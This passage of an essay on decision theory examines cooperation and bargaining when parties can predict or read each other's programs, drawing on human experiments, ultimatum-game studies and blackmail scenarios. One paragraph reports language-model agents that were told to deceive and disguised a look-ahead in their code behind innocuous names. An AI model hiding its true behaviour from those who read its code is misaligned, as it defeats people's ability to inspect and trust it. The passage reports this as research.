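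The payer in the running example cares only about its own total, so it gets little from this argument. Christiano thinks selfish agents, and agents who update on what they see, would probably need the other side to run more detailed simulations. He is least sure of the step that assumes the other player has accurate beliefs about the group and is ignorant only of who you are. A driver with a fixed, false stereotype of travellers won't change her mind just because one more of them is willing to pay. Christiano says there is a good chance that his basic picture is completely wrong.

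### Can people predict who will cooperate?

In 1993, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested how well people can predict each other's choices in a prisoner's dilemma. According to *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016), 99 participants who hadn't met before talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing they would then play the game. Each participant predicted what the other two would do. Two cooperators got $2 each, two defectors $1 each, and a lone defector got $3 while the other player got nothing. Anyone planning to defect therefore had a reason to seem trustworthy, but the predictions were still right more often than chance.

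Sparks and colleagues ran three more studies and reanalysed the existing evidence, including replications by Brosig in 2002 and by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt in 2012.

| Study | Participants | Predictions | Length of conversation | Group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, Gilovich and Regan | 99 | 198 | 30 minutes | 3 |
| Brosig | 143 | 394 | 10 minutes | 2 |
| Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt | 158 | 158 | 10 minutes | 2 |
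| Sparks and colleagues, first study | 60 | 168 | 25 minutes | 3 or 4 |
| Sparks and colleagues, second study | 84 | 167 | 30 minutes | 3 |
| Sparks and colleagues, third study | 158 | 283 | 10 to 20 minutes | 2 or 3 |

The first of their own studies found no evidence that people could do better than chance, but their meta-analysis supported the original finding.

This is good evidence that people can learn something about a stranger's disposition from a short conversation. But beating chance isn't enough for the driver, who needs to know how often the people she expects to pay actually do. That figure can be high even if she has no skill at predicting. If 70% of people cooperate, someone who always predicts cooperation will be right 70% of the time.

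These studies measured how accurate the predictions were, so they don't show whether being able to read each other made people cooperate more. They also give little evidence about motives. A cooperator might have been kind, honest or worried about meeting the other players again. Sparks and colleagues think that students who had just talked face to face with others from their university probably sensed that their choices could have consequences for them later, even when the experimenters promised anonymity. In the third study, the choices weren't secret. The players also chose without knowing what their partner had done, whereas the payer in town decides after getting its ride.

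### What a promise changes

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) studied a game that is more like the rescue, because one player has to trust the other first. If player A stays out, both players get $5. If A goes in, player B chooses whether to roll a die. If B doesn't roll, B gets $14 and A gets nothing. If B rolls, B gets $10, and A has a five-in-six chance of getting $12 and otherwise gets nothing. If A gets nothing after going in, A can't tell whether B didn't roll or rolled and was unlucky.

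They ran 15 sessions with 24 to 36 people in each. In some, B could send A a written message before A chose. In others, A could write to B, or nobody could write. B had to choose before finding out whether A had gone in, and the choice counted only if A had. B is therefore more like a payer who must authorise the transfer before learning whether it will get a ride than like the payer in town.

Messages in which B promised to roll led to much more cooperation. Because some groups had no messages, this is better evidence that communication changed behaviour than the prediction studies provide. But A could learn only as much about B's disposition as B's note revealed.

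Charness and Dufwenberg explain the effect by guilt aversion, a dislike of letting others down. Let τ be B's estimate of the probability A gave to a roll, and γ how sensitive B is to guilt. Not rolling is worth 14 − 10γτ to B, and rolling is worth 10, so B rolls if γτ is above 0.4. If γ is 0.5, B rolls only if τ is above 0.8. A promise can raise A's expectations, and B knows this, so making the promise gives B more reason to keep it.

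Later experiments tested this explanation:

- In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg allowed B to send only a bare promise or nothing. People then behaved much as they did without messages. The evidence mostly favoured guilt aversion over a dislike of lying.
- *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* used a double-blind procedure to test whether people kept promises because of an outside observer or their reputation. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones, which suggests that they had internal reasons.
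- Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, tried to separate guilt about other people's expectations from a wish to keep promises. He found that expectations couldn't explain the effect, and concluded that people care about keeping promises for its own sake.

Whichever explanation is right, the promise changes what B wants, so B prefers to roll when choosing. The running example excludes this motive. The experiments help explain why a driver might sensibly take a human traveller's promise seriously, but they don't show anyone paying *because* the other side predicted it.

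To test for that motive, an experimenter could tell half the participants that a computer had given them money because it predicted they would give some back, and the other half that they had won the same amount in a coin toss. Participants would make no promises, and the experimenter would destroy whatever they gave back, so keeping the money would let nobody down. If the first group gave back more, that would be some evidence that people treat the prediction itself as a reason to give money back.

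### Language models that read each other's programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tested whether language models can tell from a program's code how it will behave. The models read 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the experimenters removed comments and informative class names, and 84.2% when they also scrambled the other names in the code. The models did significantly worse on programs that used randomness. Newer models may well do better.

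A driver who was right 88% of the time about both payers and refusers could profit from acting on her forecast only if more than 12% of travellers were payers. But the test used programs from a public library, written by people who weren't trying to fool a predictor.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a language model, Kimi-K2, write programs that played against each other. At each of ten stages, an agent could study its opponent's previous program before writing a new one, and the new program could read the opponent's current code while it ran. The agents played either ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or a coin-collecting game on a grid.

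The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple programs that responded to the opponent's earlier moves, such as versions of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

Some agents had instructions to deceive their opponents if it helped. In the coin game, one of them planned to predict its opponent's next move while making its program look like a simple rule for chasing coins. It intended to use a decoy function and harmless-sounding names. The finished program left out the decoy but kept the hidden look-ahead, under names such as "score_after". Code can therefore be fully visible but still hard to read correctly. Overall, though, the deceptive agents didn't score much better than their opponents.

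In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were meant to cooperate with similar programs. They cooperated in 85.5% of their moves overall, and in 305 of 306 cases after a round in which both had cooperated.

None of this shows that reading code increased cooperation, because there was no comparison group in which the programs couldn't see each other's code. We also can't infer much about the agents' motives, because the prompts told them to be cooperative, to be deceptive or simply to seek the highest score, and playing the same opponent repeatedly gave them ordinary reasons to cooperate.

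### How much the other side has to see

Players may be able to cooperate without seeing each other's whole program. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) considers players who see only one number, a noisy measure of how different their policies are. Each player chooses a threshold and cooperates if the number is at or below it. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

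In one version, the payoffs are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 3. If both players choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate. If one lowers its threshold to 0.9, it cooperates only 80% of the time, which raises its average payoff by 0.2. But the other player then sees a larger difference between them and cooperates only 90% of the time, which lowers the first player's average payoff by 0.3. Neither player can gain by lowering its threshold, even though neither can read the other's policy with any precision.

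The signal still has to change when the policy changes, because a constant signal leaves only the equilibria of the original game. Cooperation may also be hard to find. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, two learning agents that started with random policies usually ended up defecting. Agents that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves reached partial cooperation.

Duclaux and colleagues measured how much information cooperation needs in a population of eight hand-written programs that play the prisoner's dilemma. Their transparency level is the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that a signal removes, from 0 (the signal reveals nothing) to 1 (the signal identifies the opponent exactly). They also varied caution, the minimum required probability that the opponent is one the program would cooperate with. The driver's rule of requiring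 at least a 50% chance of payment is similar to a caution level of 0.5.

At that level, full cooperation became possible at a transparency of 0.14 when the signal reflected how the programs behaved, and at 0.07 when it reflected how their code was written. More cautious programs needed more information. With the behavioural signal and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that demanded certainty cooperated only when transparency was complete.

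These sharp thresholds depend on an assumed answer to an unsolved question in logic about how long certain proofs have to be. If the opposite answer is correct, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues varied transparency while keeping the payoffs and the set of programs fixed, so access to information clearly changed cooperation in this experiment. Language models helped write the proofs behind the results, but the players were eight fixed programs, so the experiment isn't evidence about how language models behave. A program that cooperates after finding a proof does so because someone wrote that rule into it. The experiment therefore can't show whether an agent free to choose would see the other side's forecast as a reason to pay.

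## How much to pay, and when to refuse

The example so far has fixed the driver's price at $1,000. But a driver who has the payer's source code can find out how much more she could get. She runs the program on "you are now in town, she asks for $500,000" and sees whether it pays, then tries a higher or lower price, halving the range each time. After about 20 runs she knows, to the nearest dollar, the highest price the program accepts, and she can charge that.

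A payer that considers each price on its own will accept nearly anything. Suppose the driver predicts perfectly and asks for $999,999. Paying leaves the payer with $1, and a payer that would refuse never gets the ride, so the argument for paying $1,000 also supports paying $999,999. With a driver who is right 99% of the time, refusing is worth $10,000 and the payer's limit drops to about $989,899. Either way, she gets almost all of the $1,000,000. (Nobody can overcharge a CDT or EDT agent like this, but only because nobody gives it a ride.)

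This payer wrongly takes the price as given. The driver chose it after seeing how the program responds to every price, so those responses determine the price. An updateless payer should therefore compare whole policies, including "pay up to $1,000 and refuse to pay more". A driver who reads that cap can't get more than $1,000, but she still makes $500 by driving at that price, so she drives.

The payer's cap works only if the driver adapts to it. She could instead submit a program that leaves behind anyone who won't pay $999,000. A designer who sees her program before writing the payer's will leave out the cap, since ending up with $1,000 is better than nothing.

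| | Driver charges the most the payer will accept | Driver leaves anyone who won't pay $999,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Payer accepts up to $999,000 | $1,000, $998,500 | $1,000, $998,500 |
| Payer accepts up to $1,000 | $999,000, $500 | $0, $0 |

Whoever gets the other side to adapt gets nearly all the gain from the deal, and if neither adapts, the payer stays in the desert. The folk theorem doesn't settle the price, because it allows both extremes and everything in between.

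### Dividing ten dollars

Game theorists study this kind of standoff with the ultimatum game, which two players play only once. An experimenter puts up $10, and the proposer offers the responder a share. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky argues that CDT and EDT responders would both accept $1. The CDT responder accepts because doing so makes it $1 richer than refusing. The EDT responder accepts because, once it has seen the offer, its choice is no longer evidence about what the offer will be. A proposer who knows they will accept $1 offers $1.

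An updateless responder can do much better against a CDT proposer who simulates it. Its policy is to refuse anything below $9. The proposer tries every offer from $1 to $9 on a copy, finds that the copy accepts only $9, and offers that, because keeping $1 is better than nothing.

A CDT agent accepts a bad deal in this game and misses a good one in the rescue, because in both cases it ignores how its policy affected the offer. It accepts the $1 because accepting causes a gain, and it would refuse to pay the driver because paying causes a loss.

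It is much less clear what happens when both players are updateless. Each would like to have committed first, but neither has an obvious way to do so. If a proposer gives in whenever a responder rewrites itself to demand $9, every responder has a reason to do so.

### Accepting low offers some of the time

Yudkowsky suggests an informal way out. Suppose the responder thinks $5 is fair. If it refuses everything below $5, it gets nothing from a proposer who honestly thinks that $4.99 is fair. If it accepts everything below $5, proposers will offer less. So it always accepts $5 or more, and it accepts a lower offer *q* with this probability:

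(5 / (10 – *q*))^1.01

For an offer of $4, the fraction is 5/6 and the probability of acceptance is about 83%. The proposer would keep $6 if the offer were accepted, so it gets about $4.99 on average, a cent less than by offering $5. With an exponent of exactly 1, the proposer would average $5 whatever it offered. The extra 0.01 makes each lower offer slightly worse for it. The responder averages $3.33, and both lose money when it refuses.

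The table compares this rule with acceptance rates from one of the studies of human players that Yudkowsky cites.

| Offer | Rule accepts | Proposer's average under the rule | People accept | Proposer's average against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | 20% | $1.80 |

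People reject low offers far more often than they need to just to make those offers unprofitable. Yudkowsky thinks this might still make sense when proposers can't tell responders apart. Suppose most responders accept $3 with a probability of 70%, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average. If more than one responder in 14 is a pushover who accepts $3 with a probability of 90%, offering $3 becomes profitable, and the others have to reject it more often to deter it. A driver who reads the code can tell a pushover from a tougher payer, so the tougher payer doesn't have to make up for the pushovers.

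The proposer also needs protection against greedy responders. If a responder accepts only $9, the proposer can offer $5 and let the deal fail, or offer $9 at most about 55% of the time, so that the responder averages less than $5. Yudkowsky makes an exception for things that nobody designed. If a field yields an "unfair" amount of grain, you should still harvest it, because the field won't yield more if you refuse. People seem to make a similar distinction, since they accept $2 far more often when they know the experimenter didn't let the proposer offer more.

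The proposal comes from private discussion, and Yudkowsky says nobody has derived a formal solution from scratch in any plausible system. He devised the proposal after Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can both avoid all waste and leave the other side no reason to lie about what it wants. The rule therefore deliberately wastes a little. When the offer is $4, the players lose the whole $10 about 17% of the time.

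To apply the rule, someone also has to decide what amount is fair. Yudkowsky's example is the Shapley value, which gives each player the average of what they add by joining first and by joining second. The first player to join adds nothing and the second adds $10, so each gets $5. He argues that once players expect each other to treat some division as fair, none of them can gain by claiming a larger share. He doesn't derive the Shapley value from any principle of decision theory.

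In the rescue, it isn't obvious which division is fair. The trip creates $999,500 of value, so an equal split would put the price at $500,250. A payer could just as reasonably think $1,000 is fair, since it is twice what the trip costs. Suppose the payer applies the rule with $1,000 as the fair price, and draws its random number before the driver looks, so that a refusal means no trip instead of an unpaid one. If the driver asks for $500,250, her gain would be $499,750 instead of the $500 the payer considers fair. The payer accepts with probability (500/499,750)^1.01, which is less than one in a thousand. So the rule works well when disagreements about fairness are small, but with one this large the payer almost never gets home.

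### The better predictor gets less

A party that can simulate the other can end up with the worse deal. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) retells a game of Slepnev's in which this happens. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing.

One player is a human, and the other is an updateless agent that can simulate the human completely. The human doesn't really understand how the agent works, but he has heard that it is a powerful predictor. He decides he can safely write 9 because the agent will foresee this and write 1, which it does.

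Soares and Fallenstein find this result uncomfortable, because the agent's predictive power has made it poorer. The agent has to adapt to the human's number because the human can't see the agent's. A driver who reads the payer's code is in the same position. If she always takes the best deal the code allows, a payer who knows only this about her can set its cap at $501 and leave her with a profit of $1.

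The agent could defend itself with a version of Yudkowsky's rule. When it foresees a 9, it could write 1 about 55% of the time and a higher number otherwise. The human would then average $4.97, less than the $5 he could have had by writing 5. But this deters only people who know about it. Someone who has merely heard that the agent predicts well will still write 9, and the agent will average 55 cents. To get a fair share, the party that can simulate has to show the other side that it is willing to refuse.

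### What people do when they can commit first

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) tested whether people use visible, binding commitments as aggressively as the theory predicts. In the experiment, 288 students in Jena, Germany, worked in pairs to divide €12 in whole euros. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing, so a deal was worth €10 more to the pair than no deal. Each student kept the same role for 16 rounds and met a new partner each round.

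There were three versions of the game, with 96 participants in each:

- **Ultimatum:** the responder set a minimum acceptable offer, which the proposer couldn't see.
- **Responder commits:** the responder first set a binding minimum, and the proposer saw it before making an offer.
- **Both commit:** both players set binding minimums at the same time, and both saw them before the offer.

If everyone is selfish and expects the others to be, the proposer should take all €12 in the first version. In the second, the responder should demand €10 and get it, because the proposer does no better by refusing. The prediction is the same in the third version, because a proposer gains nothing by committing instead of waiting to see the responder's minimum and keeping the rest.

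Responders used their commitments, but mostly to ask for about half. Chlaß and Miettinen estimate the average commitment at about €6.4. By the last round, visible minimums were €2.7 higher than hidden ones when only responders could commit, and €2.4 higher when both players could. No responder committed to the predicted €10, though seven proposers in the ordinary ultimatum game tried to keep €10 or more, a total of 39 times.

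Averaged over all rounds, responders earned €1.24 more when they could commit. By the last round the difference was about €2.3 when only they could commit and €2.4 when both could. Proposers weren't significantly worse off by then, so much of the responders' gain must have come from fewer failed deals. Agreement was 21 percentage points more likely than in the ultimatum game when only responders could commit, and 26 points more likely when both could. (The paper's conclusion says that responders who alone could commit earned more than proposers, but its own test found no significant difference.)

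A preference for equal shares doesn't fully explain this, because proposers in the ultimatum game had the same strategic advantage as committing responders and used it more aggressively. Chlaß and Miettinen instead favour the explanations that people may repay those who leave them good options and may care about how much choice each side has.

The experiment supports the idea that a visible cap can move a price. It also suggests that commitments needn't lead to deadlock, since nearly everyone in the third version ended up committing to €5 or €6. But half of €12 is an easy number to settle on, whereas a driver and a payer would have to choose between prices as different as $1,000 and $500,250. The participants also didn't have to read each other's dispositions, because software enforced every commitment.

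### Racing to commit

Agents who find no obvious compromise have a reason to commit before the other side does. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this can push consequentialists into committing too early. By consequentialists he means agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about, even if someone's malicious behaviour produced them. In a game of chicken, for example, both drivers may rush to commit to going straight, and then crash.

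The bottom right cell of the price table shows a crash of this kind. One designer hurries to submit a cap while the other hurries to submit a minimum, and together they lose $999,500. Each would have done better to think longer, but a designer who does so risks finding that the other has already committed. Kokotajlo describes his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", though he later added that they had stood the test of time.

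An agent that becomes updateless commits early, and might not have thought of everything that matters. Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose a remedy in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). They distinguish being uncertain about a possibility from never having thought of it. When a new possibility occurs to a closed-minded updateless agent, it sticks to its plan, while an open-minded one works out what probability it should have assigned to that possibility at the start, then follows the policy that would have been best from that starting point.

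In one example, a game of chicken, Alice first assumes that her opponent will predict her and respond sensibly, so she plans never to swerve. Then she sees the opponent refuse to swerve, and it occurs to her that some opponents never swerve, whatever she does.

The same thing could happen in the rescue. Suppose a payer with a $1,000 cap has thought only about drivers who charge what the cap allows. This driver asks for $900,000, and the payer realises that some drivers are stubborn and ask everyone for $900,000. Let *s* be the share of stubborn drivers.

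- **If the payer keeps its cap,** it gets $999,000 from a flexible driver and nothing from a stubborn one, for an average of (1 – *s*) × $999,000.
- **If it accepts $900,000,** flexible drivers will read this and charge $900,000 too, so it always ends up with $100,000.

Accepting is better only if *s* is above about 90%. An open-minded payer uses the estimate of *s* it should have had before it met anyone, and doesn't count the demand it has just heard as evidence that this driver is stubborn. If that estimate is 50%, it refuses to pay more than its cap, even if that means staying in the desert.

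If the payer settles on 95%, it gives in. A flexible driver can exploit this by asking for $900,000, which makes the payer think of stubborn drivers and pay her as well. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always avoid this kind of exploitation while following the policy that its revised starting point recommends. They prefer to follow the policy, because a payer that had known about stubborn drivers from the beginning would have accepted the same risk.

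Kokotajlo objected in the comments that the race starts again, because agents will compete to act "crazy" if doing so makes others take them seriously and give in. Macé and colleagues replied that this gives others a reason to tell you only about things you would have wanted to know. This is a fair defence of being open-minded, but it doesn't stop the race, because the number of stubborn drivers depends on how often stubbornness works, which depends on how many payers give in.

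*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an agent can resist this sort of pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. In April 2025 its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument, and now claims only that the method might stop a small clash between commitments from escalating.

### Revealing information on conditions

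Some deals fail because one side is hiding something. Suppose half of all drivers have trip costs of $500 and the other half $5,000, and the payer can't tell them apart. If it caps the price at $1,000, only the low-cost drivers come. If it caps the price at $5,500, they all come, but the low-cost drivers also charge $5,500. The payer would like to see each driver's accounts and pay her costs plus $500. An honest driver with high costs might be happy to show her accounts, unless they also reveal where she keeps her cash.

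*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a similar problem between two countries that are close to war. One country offers to divide some territory. The other has a strong army and could get better terms by letting inspectors in to prove it, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which the first country could then attack. So it keeps its strength secret, receives too low an offer, and goes to war.

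DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to let each side disclose information only to opponents whose commitments make it safe. The strong country's program reveals its army's strength if the other country's program commits that country not to exploit the weak point. They prove a folk theorem for such games that covers every efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.

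They also wrote a program that does this without requiring the other programs to match it exactly. It checks whether the others disclose their information and play their part, and punishes them if they don't. Cooper and colleagues note that with two players, it works much like Oesterheld's program for the prisoner's dilemma. Like that program, it occasionally cooperates without checking, which leaves it slightly exploitable. If it skips the check 1% of the time, a cheat could gain up to roughly 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

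A payer could use the same idea to protect its reservation price, the most it would pay, by showing its code only to a driver whose own program ignores that number when setting her price. But the payer has to impose this condition before she gets the code, and reading someone's code might reveal their secrets along with their commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the two in separate modules, or letting copies of both agents inspect each other in a sealed box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything. They describe all this as an ideal that neither human institutions nor AI systems could meet at the time. Conditional disclosure can prevent a deal from failing because of secrecy, but it doesn't settle the price, because the players still have to agree on which efficient outcome to aim for.

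### Why the same reasoning refuses blackmail

An agent known to pay attracts blackmailers as well as helpful drivers. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code and can predict it perfectly. He has a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the system at least $150 million each. Once he releases it, the system has a day to stop it by sending him $100 million. He is very cautious, so he releases the virus only if he is sure that the system will pay.

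A CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An updateless agent compares the policies of paying and refusing, and chooses to refuse, so the researcher never releases the virus.

| | Program that pays | Program that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Driver in the desert | Gets the ride and ends with $999,000 | Never gets the ride and ends with $0 |
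| Blackmailer with the virus | Gets the threat and loses $100 million | Never gets the threat and loses nothing |

CDT and EDT agents get the worse outcome in both rows. By the time they choose, refusing to pay the driver saves them $1,000 and paying the blackmailer saves them $50 million, so they do both. The updateless agent uses the same method in both cases and pays only where the other party helps those who pay.

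If the researcher misreads either kind of agent with probability *e*, a refuser loses $150 million × *e* on average, and a payer loses $100 million × (1 – *e*), so refusing is better as long as he is right more than 60% of the time. But if he releases the virus on everyone regardless of what he predicts, refusing deters nothing, and paying is cheaper.

Once a blackmailer has a CDT agent's source code, the agent won't rewrite itself to refuse him, for the same reason that it wouldn't commit at noon to paying a driver who simulated it at eleven. If it is sure that the copy he studied wouldn't have installed a patch that makes it refuse, it expects him to release the virus whether or not it installs the patch. The patch would then cost it an extra $50 million, so it would pay up to $49 million to avoid the patch. Soares and Fallenstein call this retro blackmail. An agent that sees its own decision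 and the copy's as the same decision installs the patch.

EDT agents are vulnerable to another scheme. Suppose there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that will cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay him $100 million if it received a certain message. He sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent wouldn't pay. The message explains all this and asks for the money.

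Once it has the message, an EDT agent reasons that paying means there is no scandal, so it pays, expecting to lose $100 million instead of $150 million. Among agents that get the message, paying correlates perfectly with there being no scandal, but that is a bad reason to pay because the payment has no effect on the scandal. Before the researcher gets in touch, an agent that would pay has an expected loss of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for one that would refuse.

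### What separates an offer from a threat

The driver and the blackmailer both tell the payer that it will lose something unless it pays. To treat them differently, the payer needs a baseline outcome to compare their terms with.

One way to tell an offer from a threat is to compare the deal with what would have happened if the two had never met. Without the driver, the payer would be stuck in the desert, so she is making an offer. Without the researcher, the AI system would keep all its money, so he is making a threat. (Gauthier's test similarly compares carrying out a threat with never having made it.) But suppose a driver normally rescues everyone for free. She reads the payer's code, sees that it would pay $1,000, and says she will leave unless it does. The payer is still better off than if they had never met, but it is paying for a rescue she would have given it for free if she had seen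 that it would refuse to pay.

A better test is to ask how this counterpart treats someone she knows will never pay. An ordinary driver leaves that person in the desert, a charitable driver takes them home, and a blackmailer does not threaten them. The payer should therefore pay only the ordinary driver. This fits the updateless calculation, which also compares how the same counterpart treats payers and refusers.

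The test doesn't determine the price. Suppose an ordinary driver asks for $900,000 but would come for $501 if the payer's program refused to pay more. Her terms are an offer worth $100,000 compared with never paying, but compared with a $501 cap they are a threat to withhold a ride she would otherwise have sold for much less. Both comparisons are accurate, so the payer needs some view of what a fair price would be to choose between them. Yudkowsky's rule takes that view as given.

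How the payer became stranded also matters. A saboteur might read the code of passing travellers, drain the tanks of those who would pay for a rescue, and then offer them a ride. She leaves refusers alone, so paying her is like paying the blackmailer. An agent that ignores how its options came about, like Kokotajlo's consequentialists, can't tell her from an honest driver, and even an agent that considers this might not know who drained the tank.

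If the payer can't tell sabotage from an honest breakdown, the right policy depends on the price. Suppose everyone has an honest breakdown with probability *h*, and people who would pay are also sabotaged with probability *b*. A refuser loses $1,000,000 in every honest breakdown, while a payer loses only the price, but loses it after sabotage too. At $1,000, paying is better unless *b* is more than 999 times *h*. At $900,000, it is better only if *b* is less than one ninth of *h*. A cap on the price helps even against saboteurs the payer can't identify, because it limits what they can earn from each sabotage.
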